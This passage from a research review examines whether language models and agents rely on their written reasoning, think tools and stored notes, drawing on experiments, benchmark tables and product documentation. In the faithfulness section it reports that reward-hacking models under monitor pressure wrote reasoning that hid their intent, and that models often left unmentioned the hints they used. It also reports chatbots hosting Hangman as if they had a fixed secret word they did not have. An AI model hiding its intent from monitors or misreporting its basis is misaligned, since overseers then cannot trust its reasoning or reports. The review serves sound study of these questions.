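where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answer.

In one of their examples, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. That is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. This sentence contains no result, but it changes which calculations come next, and from there the model usually gets the right answer, 19.

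Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that calculated something. The model may still have used its calculations. If an experimenter removes a calculation and lets the model continue, it often redoes the calculation and reaches the same answer. When Bogdan and colleagues instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations had the largest effect. In the earlier example of the 12 notebooks, "the discount covers goods only" would probably count as important by the first method and "£48" by the second.

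Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, concentrated on the same few sentences, mostly ones about planning and checking. In the binary example, blocking the model's access to the sentence with the decimal value had an especially strong effect on two much later sentences, in which the model decided to verify the value and then confirmed it. The model was therefore going back to earlier text in a way that a log of citations could miss. These findings come mainly from 20 chains of thought on ten problems. The model solved each of those problems 25% to 75% of the time, so its answers were unusually easy to change.

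### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may have effectively chosen its answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this "post-hoc reasoning" and the answer "pre-committed". Researchers look for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal values. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats as established that such probes can find answers before the reasoning starts.

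In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent's decision about whether to call a tool. Their probe predicted the decision with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal values toward the opposite decision flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model often justified the new decision in the reasoning that followed.

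This is evidence against reading the reasoning as an account of how the model decided. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning does nothing. A probe can predict a decision that could still change, just as a person could often guess it from the question. And if changing the internal values leads the model to write different reasoning, that reasoning may help change the decision.

Whether the answer depends on the notes may also change as the reasoning proceeds. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely the model was to give each answer at the end of each step. Its guesses typically shifted for a while and then settled, often within a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping once it had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.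 If the same is true of a sequential thinking tool, a long log may begin with thoughts that shape the answer and end with several that only repeat it.

As Garcia's test suggested, a note that states the final answer is a special case. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the final answer was visible in the prompt and found that this affected performance more than the reasoning steps did. Models had great difficulty getting the right answer from the steps alone.

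### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on reasoning that belonged to other problems, which goes further than changing a model's reasoning. The models had to find a path through a maze. Before giving the path, they wrote out a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Software could check every line of this record, which isn't possible with ordinary prose.

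Some models learned from correct records, others from records that had been swapped between mazes, and a third group from paths with no record. After training on 500,000 mazes, the models trained without records solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Those trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped records solved 83.3%. On a second type of maze, the models trained on swapped records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct records.

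Even among the models with correct records, about 2% of valid paths on the first type of maze and 19% on the second followed an invalid search. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for correct solutions, raised the success rate on the second type to 89.1% but made the records worse, with 57% of valid paths now following an invalid search.

These results support *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that argues against treating such text as a model's thoughts and assuming that correct steps produce correct answers. Text can help a model even if it isn't a valid argument for the model's answer.

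But a model trained on swapped records has no reason to use their content, since they never contain anything useful about the maze. For that model, the records are filler. A model trained on correct records might still rely on them, and testing this would require editing its record to see whether the path changes. Another of the paper's results hints that it does rely on them. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small share of the records, accuracy fell, and it recovered only as they swapped more. They take this to mean that records need to be consistent, not correct. The result would also make sense if the model used the records while they were mostly reliable and stopped when they weren't.

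### Changing an agent's thoughts

The most useful evidence about agents comes from *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). Its agents had to archive log files without touching locked ones. A background program occasionally announced that it had switched the lock on a certain file, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The agent could always work this out because the full history of events stayed in its context.

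Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 points at which an agent was about to act, then changed the reasoning that came before the action. Their experiment is close to the one outlined earlier, in which notes are deleted, replaced with filler or swapped. The table shows how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a log file broke the rule about locks.

| What the agent had before acting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
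|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| The same length of dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of which files were locked | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Its own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Only the agent's own reasoning nearly eliminated the violations. Dots did nothing, so the benefit in this task came from what the reasoning said.

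The accurate table gave the agent every fact it needed, yet the agent often moved files that the table listed as locked. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning both establishes the facts and connects them to what the agent may do, while the table does only the first. They found a similar pattern in the agents' older notes, where sentences that mentioned an action prevented more violations than sentences that only stated whether a file was locked, most clearly for Qwen3.5-9B. A note such as "beta.log is locked, so leave it alone" may therefore be more useful than "beta.log is locked".

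Mouseli and Moayedi also created pairs of histories that were identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They then gave each agent one history with the reasoning it had written for the other. Neither model moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning. With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, even though the history showed that it was locked. When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agents seem to have followed the conclusion of the reasoning more than the individual facts in it.

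The effect was less consistent across models when the lock had changed since the start of the episode. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. The swap made very little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own.

Outdated notes could also mislead an agent. In another test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an announcement that its lock had switched. When Qwen3-8B had to act immediately, it mistakenly moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in view and in 10 of 75 without them.

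*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar transplant, with 396 pairs of decisions. When an agent had to act partway through reasoning taken from another decision, it gave the action from that decision a probability of 60% to 67%, and its own original choice 13% to 17%. Changing the reasoning had less effect once the agent strongly preferred an action, which fits the idea of a commitment point.

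Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often ignored sentences from elsewhere. The results may differ because their study inserted single sentences, while these two studies replaced whole stretches of reasoning with text from other agent decisions, which left little in the reasoning to contradict it.

None of these experiments used a think tool or a to-do list. A to-do list would be fairly easy to test with the method in *Breaking the Chain* (2026). In that method, a model writes a checklist, rubric or query and then makes a decision. The experimenter edits the checklist so that the task's rules require a different decision, then checks whether the model changes its decision to match.

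### When the model can't do without written steps

Much of the skeptical evidence comes from questions that a model could answer without writing anything, so it is not surprising that damaging the written steps often does no harm. But a model that can't solve a hard problem in one go has to put its intermediate results somewhere. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) for a version of this argument. Emmons and colleagues say that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads that reasoning, unless they get significant help.

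Two sums that Lanham and colleagues gave their model show the difference. An experimenter could change one written step in each and then ask for the total.

| | Easy sum | Harder sum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 264 + 964 | 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34 |
| Written steps | 264 + 900 = 1,164, then add 64 | 181 + 140 + 79 + 92 |
| Change | 1,164 becomes 1,264 | 181 becomes 191 |
| Total if the model ignores the change | 1,228 | 492 |
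| Total if the model uses the changed step | 1,328 | 502 |

A model that can add two three-digit numbers at once can get the first total directly or from the written steps, so it can answer 1,228 whatever the steps contain. If it can't add eight numbers at once, it has to use the four partial sums to get the second total, and it will probably answer 502. The original eight numbers are still in the context, so it could check that 95 and 86 make 181, but it would first have to suspect a mistake and then redo the work.

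Lanham and colleagues tested models on sums of 2 to 16 terms. Reasoning changed the models' answers more often on harder sums and less often in larger models. Whether a sum is too hard therefore depends on the model, and the second sum may well be easy for a current one.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the argument on a much larger scale. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then got the answer wrong.

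| Model | Grade-school math | Exam questions on many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the math problems and made verbal changes in the rest, such as asserting a wrong answer. It is fairer to compare an easy set and a hard set that both had changed numbers. For Gemma, the error reached the answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math and 64.5% on a set of long arithmetic expressions. For Llama, the rates were about 12% and 78%. The size of the numerical error made little difference. Among the exam subjects, which all had the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a set of global facts.

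Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of change, but this understates the role of the change. On the same long arithmetic expressions, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while verbal changes did so only 18.6% of the time. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because the change also has to affect something the calculation uses.

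Some of the answers marked wrong on the hard reasoning tasks were also scoring errors. Human reviewers agreed with the marking on only 60% of a sample of these answers. In a separate random sample, they put the error rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That was still higher than the rates for exam questions (15%) and grade-school math (zero), so the overall pattern holds. Scoring errors are probably less common on the long arithmetic problems, since software can compare the final numbers directly.

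DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three models with special training in reasoning, is the main exception. It usually recovered from the error, but it may have either corrected the wrong step or ignored it. The automatic labels can't settle which, because the share of recoveries they counted as ignoring the error varied enormously with the instructions given to the labeling model. The difference matters for notes because a test of whether the answer depends on their content can't distinguish the two cases. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has read the step and responded to it, but its answer is the same as if it had ignored the step.

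Following a wrong step doesn't prove that the model needed the step, either. It might have been able to solve the problem without writing anything, but trusted what was there. To show that the model needs the steps, an experimenter also has to remove them and see it fail, as Lanham's model more often did on algebra. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that it is risky to judge a think tool by easy tasks, because a model that ignores its notes when it renames a variable may depend on them when it traces a bug through six files.

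### Relying on notes without reporting honestly

A model may rely on its written steps and still be influenced by something they leave out. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that tests using hard problems and edited steps can show that a model uses its written reasoning, but not that it uses nothing else or writes down everything relevant.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the gap by putting hints about the answer into the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* examines how often models that relied on a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate was often below 20%, although it was much higher in some settings.

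The argument from difficulty doesn't rule out that a model's notes omit the reason for its answer. A model may need to write down the partial sums of a long calculation, but it can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything. Its notes would then show the calculation but not that its final answer came from the hint.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. Brauer and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure to satisfy a monitor that reads the reasoning can lead a model to hide its intent. The model still cheats, but it writes reasoning that the monitor accepts, so someone who judged it by that reasoning could wrongly conclude that its behavior had improved.

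## Do models use notes that hold information found nowhere else?

Models can use such notes well when software puts them back into the context at every turn. In the clearest test, four models hosted games of Hangman and had to stick to one secret word. They passed in 2% to 12% of games without notes and in 76% to 100% when they had to keep a note. Evidence from longer tasks is more mixed. Agents sometimes fail to write down what they will need, and in one study they acted on the correct record in only 30 of the 55 cases where it was in their context.

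Most notes from a think tool restate the context or work something out from it, so a model can often answer correctly without using them. For example, it can calculate the price of 12 notebooks again. But if a note records a word that the model picked at random, the model can't work out the word from the context. If it later gives the right word, it almost certainly used the note.

### A game that needs a hidden note

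In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model can't host the game reliably in an ordinary chat, where it sees only the messages the other player also sees.

Suppose the model has thought of a six-letter word and the user guesses "a". If the word is "planet", the model should put an "a" in third place. If it is "puzzle", the model should answer that there is no "a". The chances of each possible reply y depend only on the conversation so far, H, and the new guess, x:

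y ~ π(· | H, x).

The secret word isn't in H or x, so the chances of each answer are the same whichever word the model had in mind, and it can't be reliably right for both. The proof doesn't rule out success by a model that always chooses the same word, such as "planet", because that model has no need to remember its choice. Favorite words may account for some of the games that models passed without notes.

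To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the letters so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four, and hadn't already given the word away. A model that answered at random would pass about 3% of the time. In another task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose.

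The models' notes had sections for plans, facts and current observations, and were usually under 100 tokens long. In the optional version, the model decided when to call a tool to update its note, while in the required version the software made it do so at every turn. The table gives results for the simplest way of updating, rewriting the whole note. The last column is for models that kept all their earlier reasoning instead, which took about ten times as much text. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

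| Task and model | No notes | Optional notes | Required notes | All reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 50% | 76% | 94% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 72% | 98% | 82% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% | 92% | 94% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 46% | 70% | 66% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 50% | 96% | 54% |
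| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 18% | 16% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 26% | 56% | 82% |

Extra text can't explain the gains in Hangman. Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which add stored text to the prompt but take it from the public conversation. One of them saved the user's guesses and the number of lives, but not the word. With these systems, the models passed only 0% to 14% of Hangman games. (One model did reach 50% on the diagnosis task, perhaps because the symptoms it had already mentioned narrowed down the illness.)

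The models did worse when updating the note was optional, and Qwen3 32B hardly benefited. The software put the current note in the prompt either way, so the model most likely often failed to write the word down rather than failing to read it. Complicated editing tools also caused problems. GPT-OSS 20B passed 76% of Hangman games when it rewrote the whole note each turn, but 30% when it had to patch individual lines.

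Qwen3 32B is the main exception. On the diagnosis task, neither notes nor its full reasoning helped it much. It often named the illness in the conversation, which counts as a failure no matter how good its notes are.

This is an easy test of reading notes, though, because the note labels the word as the secret and the final questions ask about it directly. The score, as defined, also doesn't measure whether the model's earlier replies about letters fit the word it later revealed.

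### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3 shows a summary of its reasoning, which revealed that it had chosen "galaxy". When the researchers asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, and its reasoning now referred to "jungle". Standard chat interfaces delete a model's built-in reasoning after each reply, so Gemini's choice was gone by the next turn. ChatGPT and Claude also played as if they had a fixed word. All three chatbots admitted that they had none, but only when challenged.

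A think tool might avoid this problem. If the application keeps tool calls from one turn to the next, a model could store its secret word in a thought and use it when the next guess arrives. This could be a good reason to offer a think tool even to a model with built-in reasoning, but the Hangman study didn't test that setup.

Some systems keep the reasoning instead. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from an AI company, describes a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls and is given all of its earlier reasoning at every step. Each step adds the reasoning, the tool call and the result to the history. If software drops the reasoning, only the tool call and the result remain, and the model has to work out its plans and partial conclusions again.

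Whether the reasoning survives depends on the application as well as the model. Soon after M2's release, MiniMax (2025) complained that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface couldn't send earlier reasoning back. Anthropic's interface could, but many applications didn't use the feature. MiniMax published these scores to show what M2 lost as a result.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning kept | Difference in points |
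|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 67.2 | 69.4 | +2.2 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 64 | 87 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 31.4 | 44.0 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | General questions that need tools | 67.9 | 75.7 | +7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 66.0 | 72.0 | +6.0 |

The larger gains suggest that M2 uses its earlier reasoning when it can see it. The gain in bug fixing is no bigger than the differences between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found on the same benchmark, and MiniMax doesn't say how many runs it made. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a similar comparison without numbers and lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, but in the 2025 figures software engineering has the smallest gain. One possible reason for the small gain is that edited files and test results preserve much of what the model has worked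 out, so it can do without its old reasoning.

The comparison also has a serious confound, since some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format of the history. MiniMax trained M2 on examples in which reasoning, actions and results alternate, and a history with the reasoning stripped out is unlike those examples. A model trained without its old reasoning might learn to put important conclusions in its visible replies, and would then lose much less. Testing such a model alongside M2 would show how much of the gain from keeping old reasoning depends on training. Replacing the old reasoning with filler would show whether its length mattered.

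Even MiniMax didn't keep everything when it tested a later model, M2.7, on BrowseComp. Its software dropped all earlier replies and tool results once the model had used 30% of its context. M2.7 scored 77.8, but there is no comparison to show whether dropping the text helped or hurt.

### Notes that outlast the context

In a long task, software eventually has to clear old text, and a note may then be the only record of what that text contained. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its note tool resembles a think tool, with fields for the text, a reason and a category such as "fact" or "constraint". But the software stores these notes outside the conversation and adds the current ones to later prompts, so the agent still has them after the software shortens the history. The agent can also replace outdated notes.

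In one logged task, the agent had to send photos to two clients. Sarah had paid her $800 invoice, so she should get her full gallery. Emily had paid only $250 of $500, so she should get a watermarked preview and a reminder. The agent noted Emily's balance and the preview rule at its 46th decision. At its 233rd decision, long after the bank records had left its recent context, it attached the right preview to Emily's email. It received full credit for the task.

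This is what a successful use of notes would look like, but the agent might have managed without the note, because the software's own summary, which was in the context at decision 150, also contained the payment rule. The report's comparisons between stages of training don't show whether the note was needed either, because they change the model but not its tools. In another successful task, only 4 of the agent's 253 tool calls were notes.

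A note tool doesn't make it easy to carry information from one place to another. The largest NorthCUA model has the same tool when it works in a browser, but it completed only 35% of tasks that spanned several websites, compared with 76% of tasks on a single site. The multi-site tasks may be harder for other reasons too, since a smaller version of the model took almost three times as many steps on them as on single-site tasks.

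Experiments that take stored records away give better evidence, although software rather than the model may have written some of the records. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent on simulated science experiments and hid its stored observations and progress from the model. The agent then needlessly repeated at least three observations in 48 of 241 tasks, up from 14. It had apparently been using the record to avoid repeating observations. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) removed a similar record of exploration and progress from an agent doing household chores in a text game. Its success rate fell by 15.7 points on tasks like those it had learned from and by 17.9 points on less familiar ones.

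*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) also found that an agent scored lower on 93 tasks involving several applications without its system for managing state and context. But that system does more than keep notes, and the experiment ran only once.

In the longest case, MiniMax had M2.7 work on 22 machine-learning competitions for 24 hours, writing a memory file and a critique of its own work after each attempt. The model's results improved over time, and it averaged a 66.6% medal rate across three such trials. This case is harder to interpret because MiniMax scored the best version the model produced for each competition, so the results would probably have improved with more attempts even if the model had ignored its notes.

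### How often do agents act on a stored fact?

*AMemGym* (2026) separately measures three ways an agent's memory can fail. The agent may not write information down, may not retrieve it, or may retrieve it and not use it. Failures to write and retrieve became more common as conversations with an assistant got longer.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents use their notes. It tested agents on tasks that depended on stored facts. In 55 episodes of the hardest tasks, the retrieved records included the correct and most recent value. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them (55%, with a margin of error of about 13 points). Improving the retrieval system barely changed this rate. Agents with a full transcript of earlier events also ignored up to half of the facts when a task involved several.

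This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a model will use whatever text software gives it. Fan and colleagues found that agents seldom fetched old text with a recall tool, but the agents in this study already had the text and still often failed to act on it. Hangman may be easier because the question refers directly to the note. During a task, an agent has to recognize by itself that a stored fact matters for its next action, possibly with an older version of the same fact nearby. The records in this study weren't notes the agents had chosen to write, so agents might use their own notes more or less often.

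### When the note is wrong

If a note is the only record of something, the agent can't easily tell when the note is wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that a mistake can spread, because what an agent has stored affects its decisions, which affect what it stores next. Repeated summarizing also gradually removes rare details. Du gives the hypothetical example of an instruction never to call a company's live database directly, which might survive one summary but disappear by the third.

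The experiments show less consistent harm than this argument might suggest. Outdated notes misled one of the agents that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, but in *When Does Memory Help?*, outdated records did statistically significant harm in only one of the memory designs. Another design showed signs of harm when a language model chose which facts to store, because the model accepted corrupted records that a simpler program using fixed patterns had rejected.

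*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found no clear harm from outdated notes in a robot system whose software recorded the coordinates of objects. After moving an object, the researchers compared 100 attempts with the old coordinates in memory and 100 without them. Removing the coordinates turned 15 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 53% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The written summaries stayed in memory, so the test didn't remove everything that might have misled the robot. A robot with a camera can also check where an object is now, while a model hosting Hangman has nothing to check its note against.

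## Do models with built-in reasoning still gain from added note-writing?

Models with built-in reasoning probably gain little from added note-writing on most tasks, although the evidence is mostly indirect. A model that can already reason between tool calls has little need for a second place to do it, and Anthropic now recommends built-in reasoning over its own think tool in most cases. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. In their study, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, which both have built-in reasoning, each scored lower on two of three sets of tasks when made to write a thought at every step. An optional tool might do less harm or even some good.

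### The gap that the think tool filled

Anthropic presented the think tool alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before it started to respond. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, it couldn't do so between tool calls. The think tool gave it a way to reason at those points. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the tool worked independently of the new reasoning mode, and he expected other companies' models to benefit from the same technique.

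Developers have since trained models to reason between tool calls without a think tool. Through reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools, a model can learn to reconsider its plan after a surprising result, without written instructions for what each thought should contain.

Most early Claude 4 models reasoned between tool calls only if developers turned on a special setting, while newer models do it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists reasoning as on by default from Claude 5 onward, and developers can't turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

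Anthropic added its note recommending extended thinking on December 15, 2025, almost nine months after the original post, according to a Japanese copy of Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025). The note gives no figures. The post below it still recommends the think tool for long chains of tool calls and for tasks with many rules. That advice was sensible in March 2025, because Claude couldn't yet use its built-in reasoning in the middle of such a chain.

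On a newer model, a think tool would duplicate much of what the model already does, and a developer can put the tool's instructions in an ordinary prompt. The tool's remaining benefit is a record that people can read.

Forcing the model to use the tool can replace its built-in reasoning. Some Claude models let a developer require a particular tool call, but the response then starts with that call, with no built-in reasoning before it. Several of the newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, don't allow forced tool calls. A developer could still use the prompt to ask for a thought, and Claude could then reason before writing it.

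Built-in reasoning leaves some gaps where an optional think tool might help. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that in a series of tool calls, Claude does most of its reasoning just after the user's message and may skip it when it only has a tool result to process, even at the highest effort settings. Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. However, Anthropic advises first raising the effort setting, which controls how much work Claude puts into a response, and adding instructions only if that isn't enough. For example, an agent's software could add "Please think hard before responding" to messages that call for planning. Anthropic recommends testing such instructions on a sample of real requests, with and without them.

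### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

Telling a model to think step by step is the simplest way to add written reasoning, and it seems to do little for models that already reason. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. One told it to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third gave neither instruction and let the model choose its own format.

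The five models without built-in reasoning generally did better on average with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4%, which wasn't statistically significant. Step-by-step answers took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds.

The results were worse when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right all 25 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1%, but GPT-4o showed no significant change and the other three models did significantly worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro losing 17.2%. A model's average score can rise even as it gets fewer questions right every time. For example, a model might answer one question correctly all 25 times and another question never. If step-by-step reasoning changes those results to 24 and 10, the model's average rises from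 50% to 68%, but it no longer gets any question right all 25 times.

The direct prompt, which told models not to write out their reasoning, also makes the gains look larger than they would be in normal use. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning by default, so part of the gain came from removing a restriction that few users would impose.

Among the three models with built-in reasoning, the average rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt lengthened response times by 20% to 80%, or about 10 to 20 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, answering 13.1% fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts.

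This is good evidence that a generic instruction to reason is redundant for such models, at least on exam questions. It is weaker evidence about a think tool, because the models had no tools and answered in one go, without having to deal with new information halfway through. The tool's instructions can also be much more specific than "think step by step", and specific instructions seem to account for much of the improvement in Anthropic's airline test.

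### When more reasoning doesn't help an agent

Agents do have to handle new information, and the value of extra reasoning varies widely among them. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having agents use MCP servers to carry out 127 tasks, such as reorganizing files, updating a database or managing a software project on GitHub. The tasks took an average of 16 rounds of the loop. Each model attempted every task four times at each effort setting.

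| Model | No built-in reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 46.9% | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 8.3% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | – | 4.3% | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | 27.4% | – | 28.3% |

GPT-5 mini clearly needed more reasoning than low effort provided. GPT-5 gained about 6 points from low to medium effort and nothing after that. GPT-5 nano was probably too weak to benefit. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 143 of 508 attempts without built-in reasoning and in 144 with high effort.

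Claude's result may be due to a setting, since Sonnet 4 could reason between tool calls only if a developer switched that on. If Wu and colleagues left it off, Claude may have done all its reasoning before its first action, when it hadn't yet seen any files or data. A think tool might then have helped it more than a higher effort setting.

The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the type of task. GPT-5's success rate on the GitHub tasks rose from 27% at low effort to 50% at high effort, but its rate on database tasks stayed between 73% and 76%. An average over all tasks can therefore hide a large benefit on some of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most with services that models rarely encountered in training.

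Extra reasoning did harm in a test of how well models choose tools. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, gave models a search engine covering about 16,000 tools and asked them to find the ones a request needed. A family planning a diving trip to Thailand, for example, needs one tool for finding dive sites and another for finding accommodation. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of chosen tools that were needed, with recall, the share of needed tools that the model chose:

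F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the model chooses both of the right tools and two unnecessary ones, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%.

Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for tools. A second version, trained the same way, also had to write a reasoning or planning step before every search. Its F1 was 46.2%, compared with 51.3% for the first version. Its recall was slightly higher, but its precision was 44.6% rather than 53.4% because it chose more tools that the request didn't need. The written thoughts often just paraphrased the request, as GPT-4o's thought about the garden hose did. Dai and colleagues attributed this to the training, which rewarded finding the right tools but not the quality of the reasoning.

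They report a similar drop for a smaller model, from 53.1% to 49.6%, but this result needs checking. The model's four overall scores with added reasoning are identical to those in another table for a different method with 4,000 tools, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Dai and colleagues also switched built-in reasoning on and off in three general-purpose models, without any special training for the task. F1 fell in all of them:

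- from 44.3% to 39.2% for Qwen3-14B
- from 42.3% to 38.8% for Qwen3-32B
- from 46.1% to 26.8% for Qwen3.6-27B

The last drop is surprisingly large. Running out of tokens may explain part of it, if the 30,000-token limit that Dai and colleagues set for their own model also applied here. They report no margins of error for any of these results.

The first comparison adds written steps to a model without built-in reasoning, and the second turns built-in reasoning on, so neither adds notes to a model that is already reasoning. They still count against the assumption that an agent always gains from more thinking, whatever form it takes.

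In another test, reasoning improved an agent's writing more than its actions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which Gemma-4-26B planned the work in 40 industrial maintenance scenarios with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning raised the clarity score from 61% to 92% and reduced hallucination from 12% to 5%. It also made each scenario take about 21% longer, and didn't change how well the agent retrieved data or whether it did steps in the right order. With only 40 scenarios, the drop in hallucination could easily be due to chance, but the gain in clarity is too large to be.

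### Reasoning instead of acting

Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip a tool it needs. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found several examples of this in a system built from copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy, the orchestrator, planned and assigned work to sub-agents that could search the web, run code or read files.

In one case, the orchestrator tried to solve a computational problem entirely in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. Without reasoning, it had sent the problem to the code-running sub-agent and got it right. In another, it treated one part of the answer as certain and searched for confirmation instead of the answer. In a third, it concluded an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to find it.

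Żywot and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem and don't report how common it was. Overall, the orchestrator's reasoning helped far more than it hurt. The table shows success rates with built-in reasoning switched on in different parts of the system.

| Reasoning switched on in | General tasks with tools (GAIA) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition math (AIME) | Multi-step lookup (MuSiQue) |
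|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Both | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |

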